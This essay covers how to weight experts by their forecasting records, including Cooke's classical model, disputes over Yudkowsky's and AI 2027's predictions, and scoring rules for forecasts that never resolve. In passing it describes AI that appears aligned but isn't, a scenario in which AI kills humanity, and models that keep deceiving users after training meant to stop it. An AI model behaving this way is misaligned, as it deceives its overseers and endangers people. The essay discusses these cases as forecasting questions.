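Tetlock's specialists in nuclear weapons forecast better than other people even 25 years ahead. If a good record is evidence of accuracy over such periods, someone who needs an answer now can give more weight to the experts who have one, but she still has to decide how much more. Engineers have faced this problem since they began using expert opinion in large safety studies in the 1970s, and they have a standard procedure for it. People who argue about AI usually weigh one another's records informally, and they disagree about which predictions to count.

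Engineers weigh experts by their record using a procedure called the classical model. Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, proposed it with two colleagues in 1988. Analysts have since used it to study a volcano on Montserrat, foodborne diseases, and the polar ice sheets.

### Seed questions and quantiles

Colson and Cooke (2018) point out in *Expert Elicitation* that analysts turn to experts when they lack other data, so they usually can't check the experts' answers. The classical model therefore adds seed questions from the experts' field. The experts don't know the answers to these, but the analyst does or soon will. In the ice-sheet study, ten experts answered 11 seed questions.

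The expert answers each question with three numbers. If asked how many centimetres of snow fell on a mountain pass last winter, she might say 200, 350 and 600. She means that there is a 5% chance that the true figure is below 200, a 50% chance that it is below 350, and a 95% chance that it is below 600. These numbers are called her 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles. The quantiles divide the possible answers into four intervals, to which she gives probabilities of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%.

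If she judges her own uncertainty well, the true values will fall into the four intervals in roughly those proportions. The calibration score measures how far they depart from them:

I(s, p) = Σ sᵢ × ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)

calibration score = P(χ²₃ ≥ 2N × I(s, p))

Here p is the set of four stated probabilities, s is the set of shares of true values that fell into each interval, and N is the number of seed questions. I is again the Kullback–Leibler divergence. χ²₃ is a random variable with a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom, which 2N × I approximately follows if the expert is perfectly calibrated. The score is therefore a p-value, the approximate chance that such an expert would do at least this badly.

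With ten seed questions, the scores look like this:

| True values in the four intervals | Outside her 90% range | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 4, 4, 1 | 2 | 0.83 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 3 | 0.31 |
| 2, 3, 3, 2 | 4 | 0.10 |
| 3, 3, 2, 2 | 5 | 0.014 |
| 3, 2, 2, 3 | 6 | 0.002 |

For the first expert, I is 0.044, so 2N × I is 0.89. For the last, whose ranges are far too narrow, I is 0.751 and 2N × I is 15.0. Ten answers can't match the ideal counts of 0.5, 4.5, 4.5 and 0.5 exactly, so the best possible score is 0.83.

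### From scores to weights

An expert could protect her calibration score by giving enormous ranges. If all ten true values fell inside them, five on each side of her middle number, she would still score 0.55. The information score rewards narrow ranges:

information score = average over the questions of Σ pᵢ × ln(pᵢ / rᵢ)

To find r, the analyst takes the smallest range that contains every expert's numbers and the true value, and extends it by 10%. rᵢ is the share of this extended range that interval i covers. If the extended range runs from 0 to 100, an expert who says 30, 50 and 70 has an information score of 0.55 on that question, and one who says 45, 50 and 55 has 1.76.

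An expert's weight is proportional to

calibration score × information score

if her calibration score reaches a cut-off, and zero if it doesn't. Suppose the expert with a calibration score of 0.83 averages 0.55 for information, while the overconfident one averages 1.76. Their products are 0.456 and 0.003, so the first expert gets more than 99% of the weight even without a cut-off. The analyst chooses the cut-off that gives the combined forecast the best score on the seed questions. This can exclude almost everyone. In about a third of the 33 studies that Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, examined, a single expert ended up with all the weight.

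The analyst then averages the experts' probabilities rather than their three numbers. If one expert is sure that the answer lies between 0 and 10 and another is sure that it lies between 90 and 100, averaging their numbers would give a range of 45 to 55, which neither believes. In 18 of the 33 studies, averaging the experts' numbers would have produced forecasts with calibration scores below 0.05.

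Cooke objects to adding up a Brier score question by question because the total can hide a pattern. Someone who gives heads a 50% chance on every toss scores 0.25 each time, whether a hundred tosses produce 50 heads or 100, even though 100 heads would mean her forecasts were plainly wrong. But comparing forecasters would expose the mistake, because anyone who had said 90% would have scored far better.

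### Testing the weights

Performance weights beat equal weights on the seed questions in 32 of the 33 studies. That was an easy test, because researchers had used the same questions to set the performance weights. The answers to the target questions rarely become known, so researchers set the weights with some of the seed questions and test them on the rest.

Robert Clemen tested performance weights in 2008 by leaving out one question at a time. They did better in nine of the 14 studies he examined. If the two methods were equally good, performance weights would still do better in at least nine studies about 21% of the time, so he found no clear advantage.

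Cooke replied that leaving out one question biases the test. Suppose one expert says a coin has an 80% chance of landing heads and another says 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails, the experts deserve equal weight, and their combined forecast is 50%. If the analyst removes one tail, the first expert gets four times the second's weight, and the combined forecast for heads rises to 68%. That forecast is then tested on the missing tail, to which it gives only a 32% chance. Repeating this for each of ten tosses makes the weighted forecast look about a hundred times worse than the original 50% forecast.

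Cooke is right about the bias, but in his example one answer changes the experts' weights too much. A fair coin that had produced one extra head would lead to the same 68% forecast, and over ten new tosses that forecast would typically do about half as well as one of 50%.

Other researchers got mixed results. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage for performance weights when they analysed 28 studies, but not when they later analysed 40, although their figures differed from those Cooke had published. In 2014 Justin Eggstaff and two colleagues tried every possible division of the seed questions in 62 studies, which means 1,022 divisions for a study with ten questions. Performance weights did better in 45 of the studies. Some of the 62 were parts of larger studies and shared the same experts. Colson and Cooke removed these, along with any studies in their own collection, and performance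 weights still did better in 31 of the remaining 40.

For their own 33 studies, Colson and Cooke set the weights with 80% of the seed questions and tested them on the other 20%. Performance weights won in 26 studies, which would happen by chance about 0.1% of the time. When scores were averaged over all sizes of split, performance weights won in 23. Their advantage on the combined score was a factor of about 3.4 on questions that had helped to set the weights, but only about 1.4 on questions that had not.

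The advantage also came entirely from narrower ranges. On new questions, performance weights produced forecasts with twice the information of equal weights but only about three-quarters of the calibration score. That tradeoff may suit a hospital deciding how many beds to order, but it may not suit someone worried about a rare catastrophe, because a range that is too narrow leaves out the extreme outcomes she cares about. With ten seed questions, using 80% to set the weights leaves only two for the test, so each study's result is very noisy. Cooke invented the method he was testing, though he and his colleagues published the data from the earlier studies for others to check.

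Performance weights helped most when the panel included at least one well-calibrated expert. They beat equal weights by an average factor of 1.54 when the best expert's calibration score was above 0.05, and by 1.14 when it was not.

Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) looked at single best guesses instead of ranges. Taking the middle of the performance-weighted forecast improved accuracy by 43%, while taking the middle of the equally weighted one improved it by 29%. So about two-thirds of the gain required no information about anyone's record. An organisation with no good seed questions can still get that part of the gain by asking experts for full ranges, weighting them equally and taking the middle of the combined forecast.

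### A seed question for AI risk

Scores on AI tests would be convenient seed questions because results arrive every few months, but they may measure the wrong kind of judgement. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to forecast higher test scores. But someone can also expect human-level AI to come late because she thinks good test scores mean little. Epoch AI sees the question of how much test scores mean as a crucial difference between Eli Lifland, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, and Mechanize, the company whose founders called the doom argument unfalsifiable. Even a perfect record of forecasting test scores would not show which of them is right about that question.

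A relevant seed question should depend on something the experts dispute about the risk itself. For example, experts could estimate how often a model will still deceive users in one kind of task after developers train it to stop in another. The answer bears on whether training gives AI the goals its developers intend. If experts who put the risk at 20% give the same three numbers as experts who put it at 0.1%, the question may measure skill, but not at anything they disagree about. An analyst could use experiments that researchers have finished but not published, so that nobody has to wait years for the results. She should take them from several laboratories, because ten results about one model could all depend on the same quirk of its training.

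The classical model would still be hard to apply to extinction. It scores experts on the ranges they give for quantities, while extinction either happens or doesn't. It also tests experts only at the 5%, 50% and 95% levels. A person can be perfectly calibrated at those levels and still be unable to tell a 1% risk from a 0.01% risk.

### The case against deferring to Yudkowsky

People judging a well-known thinker usually have no seed questions, so they must use whatever predictions he happened to make. Ben Garfinkel wrote *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates* in 2022, after Yudkowsky wrote in an essay that humanity could hope only to "die with dignity". Garfinkel thought the essay contained few new arguments and had frightened people mainly because of who wrote it. Garfinkel's best-known examples are Yudkowsky's failed forecasts about nanotechnology and his own team's AI, but Garfinkel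 also included later cases that are harder to grade.

In a 2008 debate with Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky pictured a small team using a few deep insights and little computing power to write a self-improving AI that would soon transform the world. AI progress since then has required huge amounts of computing power and data, which fits Hanson's side better. But Hanson had misses too, such as praising Cyc, a project that Garfinkel considers a dead end.

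The debate also shows that a prediction's grade can depend on how the grader reads it. Garfinkel wrote that Yudkowsky thought economic output might grow by twenty orders of magnitude in little more than a week. In a footnote, Garfinkel quotes Yudkowsky saying that this "doesn't sound right" unless it refers to the last stage, after the AI has nanotechnology. Yudkowsky expects some years of slower progress before that. Garfinkel answers that the forecast is extreme on either reading. That is fair, but a grader would need to know which version to score.

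Garfinkel also criticised Yudkowsky for putting the chance of doom at around 50% in the early 2010s, when the argument relied on a sudden leap in AI's abilities that nobody had justified well. One reader replied that the simple arguments for such a leap had been strong enough all along. No event has settled which view is right, so anyone who counts the estimate as a miss is marking Yudkowsky down for disagreeing with them. Another of Garfinkel's examples was Yudkowsky's use of mathematical theorems about consistent choice. After readers suggested a more charitable interpretation, Garfinkel said he might remove the example.

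### Which predictions were chosen

Garfinkel later explained that he had been reading old papers and mailing lists and got the impression that a dramatic, overconfident belief had guided Yudkowsky at every stage of his career. He wrote down the examples that came to mind first, realised he could not show they were typical, and labelled them cherry-picked. One reader pointed out that both clear failures came from the very beginning of that career. In a follow-up comment on *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, Garfinkel conceded that he had not properly supported his conclusion about how far people should defer to Yudkowsky.

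Garfinkel stood by the charge of overconfidence. Some readers had compared the nanotechnology forecast to a silly school essay, but he replied that few people start an organisation at about twenty and spend years working on the basis of such a belief. He also denied that being early to an idea makes someone reliable, because a person may adopt it before others either because he has better foresight or because he needs less evidence to feel certain.

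The AI researcher Richard Ngo thought Garfinkel was measuring the wrong thing. He argued that anyone who opens up a new subject will get some things wrong, so we should expect a mixed record. He also suspected that Yudkowsky states his view before adjusting for other people's disagreement, while most experts state theirs after adjusting. If so, comparing their numbers directly makes Yudkowsky look more overconfident than he is.

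Ngo would correct for the overconfidence and still give Yudkowsky's view substantial weight. Suppose Yudkowsky gives an important claim 90% and everyone else gives it 10%. Ngo's example halves the 90% to 45% and gives the result 30% of the weight:

0.3 × 45% + 0.7 × 10% = 20.5%

The reader's estimate doubles, and Ngo thought that a factor of two would rarely change a decision about funding in such an uncertain field.

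Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied that the exact figure can matter a great deal. If AI has a 99.99% chance of killing everyone, work to prevent extinction by a pandemic can make a difference in only one case in 10,000, compared with half of all cases if the chance is 50%. Others thought Yudkowsky's real figure was nearer 95%, but even then the pandemic work would lose 95% of its value.

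Ngo makes a good case that Yudkowsky's past originality is a reason to read his arguments, though it is a poor reason to adopt his probability. But nothing in Yudkowsky's record shows that Ngo's correction, halving his figures, is right. It might be better to divide them by ten or leave them alone. To find out, someone would need a good number of his probabilities and their outcomes.

### Claiming skill without a score

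*Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* (Jotto999, 2022) complained that Yudkowsky boasted about his forecasting without a track record to support it. Yudkowsky had mocked Metaculus forecasters for slowly moving towards conclusions he had reached years before, but he had not entered his own forecasts alongside theirs. Jotto999 compared him to a pundit who always says a recession is coming, refuses to say when, and takes credit whenever the market falls.

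Jotto999 holds that a person has a forecasting record only if they have published forecasts in advance, with numerical probabilities and terms clear enough for people to agree on the outcome, on enough questions to rule out luck or selection. Yudkowsky had said that he avoided naming years because putting numbers on his intuitions might make them worse. Jotto999 answered that people get better at stating probabilities with practice, and that Yudkowsky could not know how good his intuitions were without testing them.

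One of Yudkowsky's defenders saw a double standard. Jotto999 rejected unscored successes as evidence for Yudkowsky, but had shared Garfinkel's post, which used unscored failures as evidence against him. Jotto999 agreed that Garfinkel's post did not provide a proper record either. The defender also thought the strict definition left out too much. The chemist Linus Pauling made great discoveries and later promoted huge doses of vitamin C on weak evidence. Most people would count both when deciding how much to trust him, though neither came with a probability.

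By the strict standard, hardly anyone in the dispute has a real track record. Yudkowsky's scored forecasts about AI include a bet he lost on AlphaGo in 2016 and a forecast of AI winning olympiad gold that was better than Christiano's. Two results are too few to support either his boast or a reputation for failure.

### Grading *AI 2027*

Daniel Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleagues at the AI Futures Project risked being proved wrong by publishing dated predictions. Their *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a month-by-month story in which AI automates programming and then, during 2027, becomes superintelligent. It has two endings, and in one of them AI kills humanity.

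Many readers paid attention to *AI 2027* because of a 2021 blog post in which Kokotajlo had described the next five years of AI. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says he got everything right, then lists exceptions. For example, the United States restricted chip exports to China in late 2022, not in mid-2024 as he had predicted, and the wave of AI propaganda he expected did not come.

His post still looks impressive, but many people were making predictions about AI, and some were bound to do well. A wider collection, *2025 in AI predictions*, includes Elon Musk's forecast that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025, which the graders call mostly false. It also includes Victor Taelin's offer to bet up to $100,000 that his company would have artificial general intelligence by the end of that year, which the company did not achieve.

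AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares the scenario's first months with what happened:

| Prediction | In the scenario | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on a coding test, SWE-bench Verified, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company's value reaches $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
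| Leading company's advantage over its American rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The coding score started at 72%, so it rose by 2.5 points instead of the predicted 13. Overall, the graders concluded that AI was advancing at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that pace, the rise to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, the graders put it between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

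The 65% depends on choices the graders made after they knew the results. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions concerned computing power, which was mostly on schedule. Counting every prediction equally gives an average pace of 75% and a median of 84%. The graders averaged by category instead because they considered computing power a less useful sign of progress. This made the scenario look worse, so the choice was hardly self-serving.

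AI Futures Project also had to decide what they had predicted, because their published graph of how long a coding task AI could complete contained an error. Progress was at 66% of the pace shown in that graph, but at 104% of the pace in a trajectory from their own model at the time. Another low score, for how much AI speeds up AI research, came mostly from a change in the starting point. They explained that a later experiment had convinced them that AI had helped programmers less in early 2025 than they had assumed.

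The graders judged most of the story's descriptive claims on pace, but some were easy to get right. They acknowledge that one long passage, about how companies train models to follow written rules, was already true when they published it. Another claim was that AI systems in ordinary use would no longer cause incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024. In 2025 a chatbot called itself MechaHitler, partly because users had encouraged it, and the graders could not decide whether to count that as a miss.

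### How much credit reaches the ending

Lifland says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that he and his colleagues accepted a trade-off. A detailed story is less likely to be true than a vague one, but it is more useful to think with, even if it probably won't happen. If a story has ten steps, each with an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the whole story has an 11% chance. That chance rises to 21% after the first three steps have happened.

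This increase is real, but it applies equally to a rival story with the same first three steps and a happy ending. Mechanize's founders could accept every row of the table about revenue and coding and still expect people to stay in control. The first months of *AI 2027* are therefore some evidence about when powerful AI will arrive, but almost none about whether it will kill anyone.

The project's own method has the same limit. Its graders check whether events are following the scenario and how fast, then speed up or slow down the rest of the story to match. They would notice if the world went in a completely different direction, but until then they change only the date of the ending.

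The dangerous part of the AI 2027 scenario is an AI that appears to share its developers' goals but doesn't. One reader of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* observed that nobody can grade the claim that a model is aligned until something goes badly wrong. Researchers may eventually learn to measure a model's goals by examining its internal workings, but without such a measurement, the scenario could score very well until its two endings diverge.

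### Rules that both sides could accept

Yudkowsky's critics and admirers could agree on how to grade a record before they know which side the result will favour. They would have to count misses as well as hits, which means starting from everything a person predicted in some period, or a random sample of it. Neither Garfinkel's list nor Yudkowsky's own list of successes would meet this standard.

The graders should settle the list of predictions, the wording and the method of averaging before they look at any outcomes. If the AI Futures Project had done this in April 2025, there would be no question about whether 65% or 84% was the proper summary. It has already given some figures for the end of 2026, including annualised revenue of $55 billion for the leading company and a near-doubling of the speed of AI software research. Someone outside the project could write down now how to grade them.

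Grading a forecast well also requires comparing it with a simple one, such as a continuation of the existing trend or the average answer in a survey. *AI 2027* was too optimistic about the coding test, but so were the people who answered a forecasting survey about 2025, who expected a score of 88% by the end of that year. The actual score was 81%. The same people expected only about half the revenue that AI companies earned, whereas the scenario's revenue figure was close. Its overall pace of 65% does not reflect this advantage over the survey.

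Small records should move the weights only a little. Statisticians shrink a person's lead over the average according to the formula

expected lead = observed lead × n / (n + k)

where n is the number of questions and k is the variance of luck on one question divided by the variance of true skill among the people compared. If luck has a standard deviation of 0.2 and skill one of 0.02, k is 100. An expert whose Brier score is 0.05 better than average after ten questions should then expect a lead of only 0.0045 on new ones. After a hundred questions she would keep half her lead.

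The classical model can seem not to account for this, since it can give one expert 99% of the weight after ten questions. Rejecting an expert with six true values outside her 90% ranges is justified, because a calibrated expert would do that badly only about once in 7,000 attempts. But when two experts have equal information scores, the model also gives one with two values outside her ranges 2.6 times the weight of one with three, and most of that difference could be luck.

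Finally, a record should count mainly in the domain that produced it. Some readers of Garfinkel's post brought up Yudkowsky's great confidence in one interpretation of quantum mechanics, while a former physicist said he respected Yudkowsky more because of his writing on physics. Neither is much evidence of Yudkowsky's judgment about AI. Likewise, the AI Futures Project's forecasts of coding scores and company revenue justify some trust in its next forecasts of the same things. To earn credit for its darker ending, it would need to predict how often training fails to give AI the goals its developers intended, and do so more accurately than people who expect the other ending.

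## Scoring forecasts that no outcome will settle

All these uses of a track record depend on someone learning the answers. Nobody can pay a forecaster this year for being right about 2100, so she has little reason to spend a week on the question or to report an opinion that might embarrass her. Economists and psychologists have designed rewards that don't need an outcome. Most of these rewards are based on comparing a forecaster's answer with other people's. Researchers can also check whether her answers contradict one another.

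### Predicting other good forecasters

In reciprocal scoring, organisers divide people with strong forecasting records into two teams. Each person submits a forecast and receives a bonus that shrinks with the squared distance between her forecast and the other team's median. She can't see that median, so she has to work out what careful people would conclude. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) argue in *Reciprocal Scoring* that this gives her a reason to research the question and report her best guess. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* describes the most accurate answer as a Schelling point, an answer people choose because they expect others to choose it.

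People could also settle on a bad answer. Karger and colleagues imagine Anna, Bob and Charlie, who win a prize if they all give the same forecast of how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They could all say 0 without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after building a serious model. If they all expect the same answer, none of them gains by giving a different one. But suppose Anna always does the work, and Bob and Charlie know that someone in the group does. Then they can win only if they all say 500 million, and a large enough prize makes it worthwhile for Bob and Charlie to build the model too. The example assumes that everyone who does the work expects to reach the same number.

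A more general version of their model includes forecasters who also care about the truth. The best forecast for such a person is

forecast = (α × T + π × M) / (α + π)

Here T is her estimate of the true answer, M is her estimate of the other forecasters' average, α is how much she cares about being right, and π is the size of the prize. If everyone's evidence is right on average, T and M are equal and she reports T. But if she believes the others have overlooked 100,000 deaths, and π is nine times α, her best forecast is only 10,000 higher than M.

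Karger and colleagues reply that she has little reason to expect such a mistake from people with excellent records. She might still know something the other team doesn't, such as the contents of an untranslated article. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding it, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.5%. But a single person who finds it must persuade many teammates before the median moves.

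### Two experiments

In June 2021 Karger and colleagues asked 1,284 people recruited online to forecast ten quantities for the end of that month, including the oil price, the temperature in New York and Covid cases in India. They told some participants that prizes would go to the forecasts closest to the outcomes, and others that prizes would go to the forecasts closest to those of a panel of superforecasters. A third group knew that the winners would be drawn at random. The table gives median errors on a scale where the random-prize group's mean is 0 and lower is better.

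| Group | Error of best guess | Error including stated ranges | Minutes spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random prizes | −0.34 | −0.32 | 37 |
| Scored against outcomes | −0.53 | −0.61 | 41 |
| Scored against superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 | 44 |
| Superforecasters | −0.87 | −0.82 | 135 |

Reciprocal scoring worked about as well as scoring against outcomes when only participants' best guesses counted. It did slightly worse when their ranges counted too, a difference that would arise by chance about 3% of the time. It also produced only two-thirds as much improvement as scoring against outcomes in the mean error of the best guesses, a measure that gives more weight to very bad forecasts.

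This is good evidence that people will work for a reward based on other people's forecasts. But the questions were easy to research, and superforecasters were already known to be good at such questions, so predicting the panel was nearly the same task as predicting the outcome. The experiment can't show that the two tasks are similar for questions about human extinction.

The other experiment used questions that nobody could settle. In the summer of 2020, two teams of a dozen accurate forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of Covid-19 under 13 different policies or combinations of policies. Ordinary conditional forecasts could have been misleading, because governments are more likely to require masks when many people are dying. A forecaster might expect more deaths with a mask mandate than without one, even if she thinks masks save lives. The organisers therefore told the forecasters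 to assume that each policy took effect immediately and that everything else stayed the same.

The two teams ranked the policies similarly, with a correlation of 0.83 for lives saved in 2020. They expected a combination of a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order to save the most lives, more than 40,000. Later research supported some of the ranking, including the small benefit of banning only large gatherings. But the forecasters considered the stay-at-home order the most effective single policy, while several later studies found weak evidence for such orders. Karger and colleagues point out that the order in their question was stricter than most that American states imposed.

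Of the 19 forecasters who completed a survey afterwards, 12 said they had always reported exactly what they believed. The other seven had sometimes reported something else, and estimated the average difference between their reports and their beliefs at about 15%. So the incentive to match others distorted some forecasts, though not by much on these questions.

### The published 0.38%

The 2022 tournament used reciprocal scoring for its long-term questions. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, most of the prize money rewarded good reciprocal scores, persuasive arguments and forecasts of smaller disasters, rather than predictions of extinction itself.

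The Forecasting Research Institute found that participants who were best at predicting others' views gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. This doesn't show that the risks are low, because people often assume that others think as they do. If the median estimate in a group is 1%, someone who believes 1% and assumes that everyone agrees will earn a perfect score, while someone who believes 20% and assumes the same will do badly, even if 20% is the better estimate. People who predict others' views well also tend to forecast short-term events well, but nobody knows whether this holds for forecasts over decades.

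In their essay for AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor accept the results of the Covid experiment but doubt that the method works for AI extinction. The method requires that more effort brings forecasters closer to the truth, and they think there is too little evidence for effort to help. It also requires that forecasters have no easier way to predict one another. Since the tournament's medians are now public, forecasters in a future tournament could start from the superforecasters' 0.38% and adjust it slightly. Their estimates might then converge even though they had learned almost nothing about AI.

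Karger and colleagues had already proposed safeguards against laziness and cheating. Organisers can choose people who value their reputations, keep team membership secret, require everyone to contribute to the discussion, and have outside judges grade the explanations. These measures would discourage forecasters from copying the old median without thinking, but even a diligent forecaster would look it up, because it is good evidence of what the other team will forecast.

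Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, call these scores a "silver standard" and propose using them alongside outcomes. Whenever organisers ask a question that will take decades to settle, they would also ask forecasters to predict the other team's median, and could give them feedback within days. The scores would be credible only if they made estimates less noisy or less biased, or helped to predict real outcomes. This condition is sensible, but the scores can meet it only on questions that do settle.

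If the bonus depends on squared distance, a forecaster would also earn almost nothing by working out whether to say 1% or 0.1%. Saying 1% when the other team's median is 0.1% would reduce her bonus by less than a hundredth as much as missing a median by ten percentage points. Organisers could use a logarithmic rule to increase the penalty, but it would still reward her for matching the other team.

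### Answers that are surprisingly common

The psychologist and economist Drazen Prelec proposed a different reward in 2004, which he called Bayesian truth serum. It suits questions that have no agreed answer, and it doesn't require the organiser to know who is competent. Each respondent gives her own answer and predicts what share of people will give each possible answer. Her score is

score = ln(xₖ / yₖ) + Σ xⱼ × ln(pⱼ / xⱼ)

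Here k is the answer she gave, xⱼ is the share of people who gave answer j, yⱼ is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions of that share, and pⱼ is her own prediction. The first part rewards answers that are more common than people predicted. The second part is zero if her predictions are exactly right and negative otherwise.

Suppose 30% of people answer yes, and everyone predicted that 20% would. Answering yes scores ln(0.30 / 0.20) = 0.41, and answering no scores ln(0.70 / 0.80) = −0.13. The inaccurate prediction also lowers everyone's score by 0.03. A minority answer can therefore score higher than the majority answer.

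To see why honesty pays, suppose researchers are asked whether the risk of an AI catastrophe this century is above 10%. Before considering her own opinion, each thinks it equally likely that 60% or 20% of her colleagues would honestly say yes. A researcher who would say yes herself has some evidence that the opinion is common, so she raises the probability of the 60% case to 75%. One who would say no lowers it to 33%. If everyone else is honest and predicts the shares in this way, the first part of the score has these expected values:

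| Her real opinion | If she answers yes | If she answers no |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.11 | −0.19 |
| No | −0.28 | 0.05 |

Both kinds of researcher do best by telling the truth, provided everyone starts with the same beliefs about how common each opinion might be. But a researcher who believes the risk is high, and is certain that only 20% of her colleagues agree, should expect a score of −0.59 for an honest yes and 0.24 for a dishonest no. People who see themselves as lone dissenters are fairly common in arguments about AI.

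Karger and colleagues note that a 2017 study by Frank and others found that the method improved honesty in online surveys. Prelec and two colleagues also suggested a way to find the truth by picking the answer that is more common than people predicted. If people are asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, many wrongly say yes. Those who know that the capital is Harrisburg say no, but predict that most others will say yes. If 35% say no when people predicted 25% on average, this second method picks no, although the majority said yes. It can do this because some people know the answer and also know why others get it wrong, whereas nobody yet knows whether AI will cause a catastrophe.

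### Paying people to predict a peer

Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser published another method, peer prediction, in 2005. Respondents give only their own answers, and the organiser uses each answer to predict someone else's. To do this, she must know in advance how people's opinions are related. In the example with the researchers, she would calculate that a randomly chosen colleague has a 50% chance of saying yes if this researcher honestly says yes, and a 33% chance if the honest answer is no. She then takes the probability that corresponds to the researcher's answer and uses a proper scoring rule to grade it against the colleague's actual answer.

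Under the log score, a researcher who believes the answer is yes expects a score of −0.69 if she says yes and −0.75 if she says no. One who believes the answer is no expects −0.64 if she says no and −0.69 if she says yes. These scores are negative, but the organiser can add a fixed payment to make them attractive.

But people may score even better by all giving the same answer. If every researcher says no regardless of what she believes, each scores ln(0.67) = −0.41, which is better than either honest score. In 2014 Alice Gao and colleagues tested a peer prediction method in a repeated online game and found that players rewarded this way learned to coordinate on uninformative answers. Most players who received no such reward, and so had no reason to lie, told the truth.

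Researchers have since found ways to reduce the reward for uninformative agreement, often by asking many similar questions and checking whether people agree more on the same question than on different ones. This works when a thousand photographs need labels, but not for the question of whether AI will cause human extinction, because there aren't many similar questions to compare it with.

### Markets that end without an answer

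Some people have suggested paying traders in a prediction market according to its closing price instead of the outcome. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) objects that a ticket in such a market has no value of its own, so its price could be a pure bubble. Researchers once paid traders in a market on scientific replications at its final prices, because the replications took much longer than expected. The market predicted 75% of the results correctly, but this did not test the idea, because the traders had expected to be paid according to the real results.

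Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, propose a more careful design. Forecasters arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts and add their own. After each forecast, the market closes with a fixed probability, so nobody knows who will be last. If that probability is 5%, the market lasts for 20 forecasts on average. The final forecast, r, takes the place of the outcome. Someone who moved the forecast from q₀ to q receives

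r × ln(q / q₀) + (1 − r) × ln((1 − q) / (1 − q₀))

If a forecaster raises the probability from 20% to 30%, she earns 0.08 if the market closes at 40% and loses 0.08 if it closes at 10%. Someone who repeats the previous forecast earns nothing, so forecasters can't profit by all giving the same answer. The last few people receive a fixed fee, because they could otherwise profit by misleading the final forecaster. For everyone else, enough new information should arrive afterwards to correct a false report.

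Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium, meaning that no forecaster gains by lying if she expects the others to be honest. The proof assumes that all forecasters are ideally rational, that they share the same prior beliefs, and that, given the true answer, knowing one person's evidence would not help predict another's. They point out that standard prediction markets need nearly the same assumptions.

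The dispute over AI fits these assumptions poorly. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that rational people who start from the same beliefs cannot knowingly keep disagreeing. After eight weeks of argument in the 2023 experiment, the sceptics ended at 0.12% and the concerned participants at 20%, so they either started from different beliefs or were not perfectly rational.

Their evidence also overlaps, because many people in the field have read the same essays. Suppose ten forecasters all read the same essay, which should double the odds of catastrophe. If the first starts from 1%, the correct estimate afterwards is about 2%. But if each person treats the earlier forecasts as separate evidence and doubles the odds again, the market will close at 91%. Every forecaster who isn't on a fixed fee will also earn money for moving the estimate towards that figure.

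Srinivasan and colleagues report that tests of this family of methods have been limited, with mixed results. The results depended on details such as how easily participants could coordinate and how hard they tried. Their paper proves that the market works under its assumptions, but doesn't test it on people.

### Do the numbers fit together?

A forecaster's answers can also be checked against each other. Suppose she puts powerful AI by 2100 at 90%, the chance of catastrophe given powerful AI at 20%, and the chance of both at 10%. Probability requires

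P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A)

Her first two answers imply that the chance of both is 90% × 20% = 18%. A trader could exploit the gap for a sure gain of $8 on a $100 ticket. The forecaster could close the gap by raising her last answer from 10% to 18%, lowering the chance of catastrophe given powerful AI from 20% to about 11%, or lowering the chance of powerful AI from 90% to 50%.

This kind of testing suits language models because a researcher can ask a model thousands of related questions in separate conversations, so that it can't refer to its earlier answers. In 2023 Lukas Fluri, Daniel Paleka and Florian Tramèr found that GPT-4 sometimes forecast sports records getting worse and then better again, although a record can only stand or improve. They also found contradictions in a chess program that played far better than any human, so even great skill doesn't guarantee consistency.

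*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), by Paleka and colleagues, extended this work with a wider set of checks. Four of them are:

| Check | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 |
| Paraphrase | The same question in different words gets the same probability |
| Consequence | If A implies B, P(A) is no higher than P(B) |
| And/or | P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B) |

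A model that gives extinction by 2050 a higher probability than extinction by 2100 would fail the consequence check, and researchers can detect this error without waiting for 2050. Paleka and colleagues measured how bad a contradiction was by the profit a trader could guarantee from it. They compared these scores with Brier scores on settled questions and found that more consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate.

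That makes consistency a useful early sign of skill, but the correlation comes from comparing different systems. A more capable model is probably better at logic and has more information about the world, so making a weak model consistent may not make it accurate. Researchers have since trained a small language model to forecast events in the news, and its forecasts of long-term events also became much more consistent. This suggests that learning to forecast can improve consistency, but it doesn't show that the long-term forecasts are correct. Paleka and colleagues also published a set of questions that will settle by 2028, and the outcomes should show whether consistency predicts accuracy over several years.

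The relationship might weaken if developers began to reward consistency itself. A model that answers 50% to every question passes all four checks in the table, though its answers carry no information. It would fail the multiplication check, because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, but a model that invented one detailed future and forecast as if it were certain to happen would pass that check as well.

### Errors that everyone shares

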